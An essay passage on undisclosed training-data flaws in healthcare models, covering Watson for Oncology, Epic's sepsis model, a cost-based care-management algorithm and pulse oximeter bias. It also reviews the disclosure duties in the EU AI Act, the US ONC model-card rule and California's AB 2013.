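Dataset builders have had similar trouble when designing data to pass a known test. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose creators selected wrong answers that fooled simple and partial-input models. A stronger model with the full input solved it easily. Removing an artifact can also create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction. MMLU-Pro added wrong answers written by language models to make the MMLU exam harder,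 but some were implausible and others were correct, according to *BenchMarker*.

Evaluators can guard against this by disclosing the flaw but keeping some of the test items private. In the ruler example, the evaluator could give the developer 200 of the 400 pairs and keep the rest. If cropping lowers the retrained model's score by one point on the shared pairs but eight on the private ones, the model has probably learned the shared images. If the drop shrinks equally on both sets, the repair worked, at least for photographs of this kind. Testing the model on new photographs from another clinic would show whether the repair works more widely, and repeating the blind search for errors might reveal that the model has picked up a different shortcut.

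Outsiders can't find wrong answers in a private test the way they did in Humanity's Last Exam. An evaluator can limit this problem by publishing the items once a newer set has replaced them.

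## Deployers who were not told: cases and legal duties

A deployer is the last party who can act on a known data flaw before the model affects anyone, and usually has less access to the data than the evaluator. Four of the best-documented cases come from American health care, where hospitals keep records that let outsiders compare a model's output with what happened to patients. The cases differ in who knew about the flaw and what the hospitals heard about it. No published study has traced a death or injury to any of the four models.

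### IBM Watson for Oncology

IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals as software that recommends cancer treatments. In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents about the software's training. According to the opening of that report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, IBM engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) in New York trained the software on a small number of "synthetic" cases, meaning hypothetical patients. The number ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, according to STAT. The recommendations reflected the views of a few specialists for each type of cancer.

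The training data therefore had two flaws. Invented patients may lack the complications of real ones, which is a form of collection bias, and the labels recorded what a few doctors at one hospital would do. Gizmodo pointed out that other hospitals might have been getting those doctors' preferences when they expected an analysis of real patients' data.

IBM knew about the problem by mid-2017. Healthcare Dive reports that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, presented the slides in June and July of that year. They included "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and raised serious questions about how IBM had built the product. IBM had nevertheless insisted that the advice relied on real patient data, and it was still promoting the software to hospitals around the world.

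Some hospitals learned of problems with IBM's system only by using it. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases." In such cases the customer informed the developer, and other customers had no obvious way to hear about the complaint.

MSK and IBM both disputed the story. MSK said it believed the unsafe recommendations came from IBM's system testing and never went to actual patients, according to Advisory Board (2018). It also said that it had first trained Watson on real patients' data and that IBM was responsible for the switch to synthetic cases. In a statement to Fortune (2018), IBM called the story neither accurate nor timely. It added that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, a figure that includes products other than Watson for Oncology.

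Fortune reports that the advice harmed no patients, and Healthcare Dive, citing STAT, reports that no patients died from it. Neither cites a study that followed patients. Some hospitals compared Watson with their own doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found that its recommendations agreed with a panel of cancer specialists in Bengaluru, India, on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. This result suggests that the flaws mattered less for some cancers than for others, although agreement with doctors does not prove that a treatment is right.

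The documents indicate that IBM knew more than it said publicly. They don't show that anyone decided to deceive hospitals, and what IBM's sales staff told each customer is not public.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and it can kill within hours or days. Epic, which makes electronic health records, built a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. By 2021, hundreds of American hospitals had the model.

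Epic trained the model using billing codes as a proxy label for which past patients had developed sepsis. Hospitals assign these codes to get paid, so a code shows that staff recognised sepsis and charged for treating it. It is a poor guide to when the condition began, which matters a great deal for a model meant to give early warning.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at the University of Michigan on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria and counted only scores from before sepsis began. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The next table shows the results at their alert threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range. Some of the counts were calculated from the others by subtraction.

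| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 33% of the sepsis cases, and about one in eight of its alerts was correct. In 183 of the stays with sepsis, it flagged a patient whom clinicians had not treated promptly, so it added something to ordinary care, but not much given that it raised nearly 7,000 alerts.

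By the counts in the table, the model classified 80% of stays correctly. MedCity News (2021) misread the AUC when it reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time. Even so, the 80% figure does not show that the model performed well, because software that never raised an alert would have been correct 93% of the time.

Epic disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic also said that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called Epic's definition of sepsis, "based on billing codes alone", imprecise and not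 clinically meaningful.

In a later Michigan study, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model's AUC was 0.87 when they used scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Once doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and antibiotics. If a model uses those orders as inputs, its predictions partly reflect what the doctors already suspect.

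In October 2022 STAT reported that Epic was revising the model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. These changes address the main criticisms.

The Michigan study counted alerts, so it could not show whether any patient did worse because of the model. Many of the patients the model missed still received antibiotics in time. The large number of false alarms could plausibly lead staff to ignore the true ones, but the study did not measure that either.

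Epic chose the definition, didn't regard it as a mistake and let customers inspect the model, so the flaw was not hidden. But a hospital that compared only accuracy figures would not have learned that Epic's figure was based on a different definition of "sepsis" from the one its own doctors used. The failure came at the fifth of the six steps, where someone has to understand what the information, which was available to hospitals, means for the use at hand.

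### The algorithm that predicted cost

Care-management programmes give extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complicated illnesses. Many American hospitals and insurers use software that predicts health costs to choose those patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such algorithm, the earlier proxy-label example, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

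The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. The reason was that Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

It also predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a fairness check on held-back cost data would have found nothing wrong.

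The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows who would have been offered help, but doctors still had some say over who enrolled. The study did not measure whether the patients who missed out became sicker.

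The developer, which news reports identified as Optum, had not hidden that the product predicted cost, and many customers bought it partly to control spending. The hospital had the records needed to calculate the difference by race, but nobody seems to have done so before the researchers. The developer therefore had no warning to withhold about how using cost as the label affected Black patients.

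The researchers told the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the developer trained a version of the model to predict a mixture of cost and illness, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The paper does not report how many customers received a corrected version.

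### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Skin pigment can affect how much light gets through. In patients with darker skin, the reading tends to be too high, so a patient who is short of oxygen may appear fine.

Researchers reported decades ago that pulse oximeters are less accurate on dark skin. Jubran and Tobin (1990) compared oximeter readings with blood samples in patients on ventilators. The reading was off by more than four percentage points in 27% of the comparisons for Black patients and 11% of those for white patients. In 2005, Bickler and colleagues showed that three oximeters overestimated blood oxygen in people with dark skin, and that the error grew as the true level fell.

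The finding had little influence on practice until the COVID-19 pandemic. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) then studied Michigan patients whose oximeters showed a reassuring oxygen saturation of 92 to 96%. Blood samples showed that the true level was below 88% for 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a public warning about the devices in February 2021. In January 2025 it published draft guidance proposing that manufacturers test them on more people with a wider range of skin tones.

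Clinical models take these readings as inputs, so an error in a reading carries over into the score. British hospitals, for example, use a score called NEWS2 to spot patients who are getting worse. On its standard scale, an oxygen reading of 91% or less adds three points and a reading of 94% adds one. A patient whose reading should be 91% but comes out as 94% gets a score two points too low, which could delay a doctor's visit.

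The error is harder to find if the label also depends on the oximeter. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict which patients will have a reading below 90%. Some patients with dark skin will have a true oxygen level below 90% while the oximeter reads higher, and both the training and test data will record them as stable. A prediction that they will be fine then scores as correct, much as the sepsis model's predictions did when they agreed with doctors.

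The evidence of harm is better here than in the other cases, but it concerns the device. Fawzy and colleagues (2022) studied COVID-19 patients whose treatment depended on their oxygen level. Among patients whom staff had not yet recognised as qualifying for treatment, Black patients were 29% less likely than white patients to be recognised at any given time. Other studies have linked undetected low oxygen to higher death rates, although the patients affected may also differ in other ways. None of these studies measured the extra harm from feeding the readings into a model.

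There is also no evidence that a model's developer knew about the error and kept it from a hospital. The information was in anaesthesia and intensive-care journals, where any developer or hospital could have read it. But the number in a patient's record is stored without the patient's skin tone or the make of the device, so people who worked only from the records had no reason to look for the error.

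### Recent cases

It is harder to establish what deployers knew in more recent cases. The models built on Kaggle's stroke and diabetes tables are close parallels, but no one has published what their clinical users were told about the data.

Another possible case is WISeR, a pilot in which Medicare uses AI vendors in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, but did not announce this publicly.

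In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The AI may have been wrong about those requests, or it may only have passed uncertain ones to people, as intended. The published accounts don't link the problems to training data, so WISeR does not yet belong with the other four cases. The case does show that a deployer can learn a lot by recording how often its staff overrule a model.

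### Which laws require anyone to pass on a flaw

In most of these cases, the developer had no specific legal duty to describe the flaws in its data to the hospital. Several laws now require AI developers to disclose information, but most concern where the data came from, and those that cover known flaws either do not apply yet or are about to end.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | Does it cover known flaws? | Position in early December 2026 |
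|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Nobody, but developers of high-risk systems must examine their own data | Developers must look for biases and gaps | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Developer to regulators | Partly: labelling, data cleaning and the system's limitations | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Developer to deployer | Yes, if they affect accuracy or create a risk | As above |
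| EU AI Act, Article 53 summary | Developer of a general-purpose model to the public | No, mainly data sources | In force |
| US health-IT source attributes | Developer of certified health-records software to its users | Yes, as known risks and limitations | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | Developer of generative AI to the public | No, mainly sources and types of data | In force since January 2026 |

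### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers developers who sell AI systems in the European Union, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and AI used for tasks such as hiring and emergency triage (Annex III).

Article 10 requires the training and test data of a high-risk system to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the intended purpose. The developer must also check the data for possible biases and identify gaps that would prevent the system from complying with the law. These checks should reveal some flaws that would otherwise go unnoticed, but Article 10 does not by itself require the developer to tell anyone about them.

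Under Article 11, the developer must write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and keep it available for regulators. Annex IV requires this documentation to include "datasheets" describing where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned. The documentation must also cover the system's accuracy for particular groups. A hospital that buys the system has no right to see the documentation.

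Hospitals would instead depend on Article 13, which requires instructions for deployers. These must state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for specific groups and relevant information about the training and test data. Of the rules in the table, Article 13 comes closest to requiring a developer to tell a deployer about a known flaw.

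How well it works will depend largely on how the words "where appropriate" are interpreted. The makers of a model that uses oxygen readings should have to mention the error in those readings on darker skin, because it is a known circumstance that affects accuracy. A developer in Epic's position could argue that its definition of sepsis was reasonable, and that the instructions need only state the accuracy measured under that definition.

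The instructions can also go out of date when someone finds a new flaw. Article 20 partly addresses this by requiring a developer that has reason to think its system breaches the act to correct the problem and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. But a data flaw triggers this duty only if it is serious enough to put the system in breach.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed them. It delayed the Annex III rules, due in August 2026, by 16 months and the Annex I rules, due in August 2027, by 12, according to an independent guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms the new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

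One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards developers are supposed to follow. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

A sepsis model or a cancer adviser would normally count as a medical device, so the later date would apply. Systems on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their developers change the design significantly. In 2029, a European hospital could therefore be using a model whose developer has never had to write instructions under Article 13.

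Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the training content. Developers use the Commission's template to list the main datasets, the most heavily used websites and other sources. The template also includes some questions on data processing, mostly about copyright and illegal content, but has no field for wrong labels or groups that the data barely covers. The article also requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. This second requirement is more useful for passing on a flaw, but the public does not see the information.

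These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and had not announced a fine under Article 53 by early December. The high-risk rules have not been enforced because they do not apply yet.

### The American model card and its repeal

Since January 2025, a US rule has required something close to the flaw entry described earlier. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health records software, published the final rule in January 2024. The rule set new requirements for "decision support interventions", which include models that predict sepsis or readmission.

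Developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, covering its purpose, training data, testing and performance. Healthcare Dive noted when ONC finalised the rule that users also had to be able to see known risks and inappropriate uses. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software. It did not cover a separate product that a hospital bought from another company.

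The rule would probably have helped with the Epic model, since hospital staff could have compared Epic's description of its data and tests with their own definition of sepsis. It would have helped less with the cost algorithm. The attributes include a measure of fairness on test data, but that algorithm looked fair when tested against cost.

In December 2025 ONC, then known as ASTP/ONC, proposed to "fully remove" these model-card requirements, in the words of its fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Its main reasons, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, were that nobody had shown the cards were useful in clinical care and that removing the requirements fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

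The California Department of Justice (2026) objected in February that the change would be a step backwards for accountability. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, with some pointing out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software.

ONC had proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria but removed only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still went ahead with removing the model cards, along with a related requirement that developers manage the risks of these tools. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

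ONC justified its decision partly by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. That is believable, and the research on datasheets gives little reason to think documents change much by themselves. But how often clinicians open a card doesn't show whether it was useful to a hospital committee that read it once, before deciding whether to install the tool. A better test would compare the purchases, restrictions and local tests of hospitals that used the cards with those of hospitals that did not.

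A developer that ignored the requirement risked losing its certification. News coverage of the repeal mentions no product that lost certification over a missing attribute, so the rule may end before anyone has tested how strictly ONC would enforce it.

ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. But many tools inside health-records software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The discrimination rule, which implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires deployers such as hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The developer has no matching duty to answer the hospital's questions. The cost algorithm did not use race, so a hospital that searched for such inputs could easily have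 overlooked it, though the rule's general ban on discrimination might still have applied.

### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers that offer generative AI systems to Californians to post a general summary of the training data. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, what kinds of labels they have and whether they include personal information or copyrighted work. The law also covers companies that substantially modify someone else's system.

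Two of the disclosures developers must make could hint at a flaw: whether and why they cleaned or modified the data, and whether they used synthetic data. A company could meet the first requirement by writing that it removed duplicates and low-quality text. It would not have to add that its annotators agreed on only 58% of the labels in one language, even if it knew.

The law would not have helped in the four medical cases, since none of the models was generative. It also sets no penalty of its own and names no agency to enforce it. California's attorney general or private plaintiffs might be able to sue under the state's general law against unfair business practices. In the best-known court case over the law so far, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state at the end of 2025 to block it, arguing that the required details about its datasets are trade secrets.

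### What a deployer can ask for in a contract

Where no law requires disclosure, a deployer can still make it a condition of buying the model. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals require the 31 attributes in their purchase agreements and ask for them again with every update. Developers of certified software already have this information for existing tools, so they could not easily object that collecting it is too much work.

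A contract could fill some of the gaps the attributes leave. The hospital could require the developer to state exactly how it defined the outcome, including when it considered the outcome to have begun. It could also require the developer to notify it within a fixed time when anyone reports a new data flaw, even if the developer disputes that it is a flaw. The last condition matters because Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about whether a reported problem was a flaw.

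A large hospital network has the bargaining power to demand such terms, but a small clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Small deployers are also less likely to employ someone who can repeat the Michigan test on local patients. An editorial published with the Michigan study, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, argued that health systems should support data scientists who can do this work. It also warned that more complex models may be impossible to check locally, which would leave hospitals more dependent on what the developer publishes.
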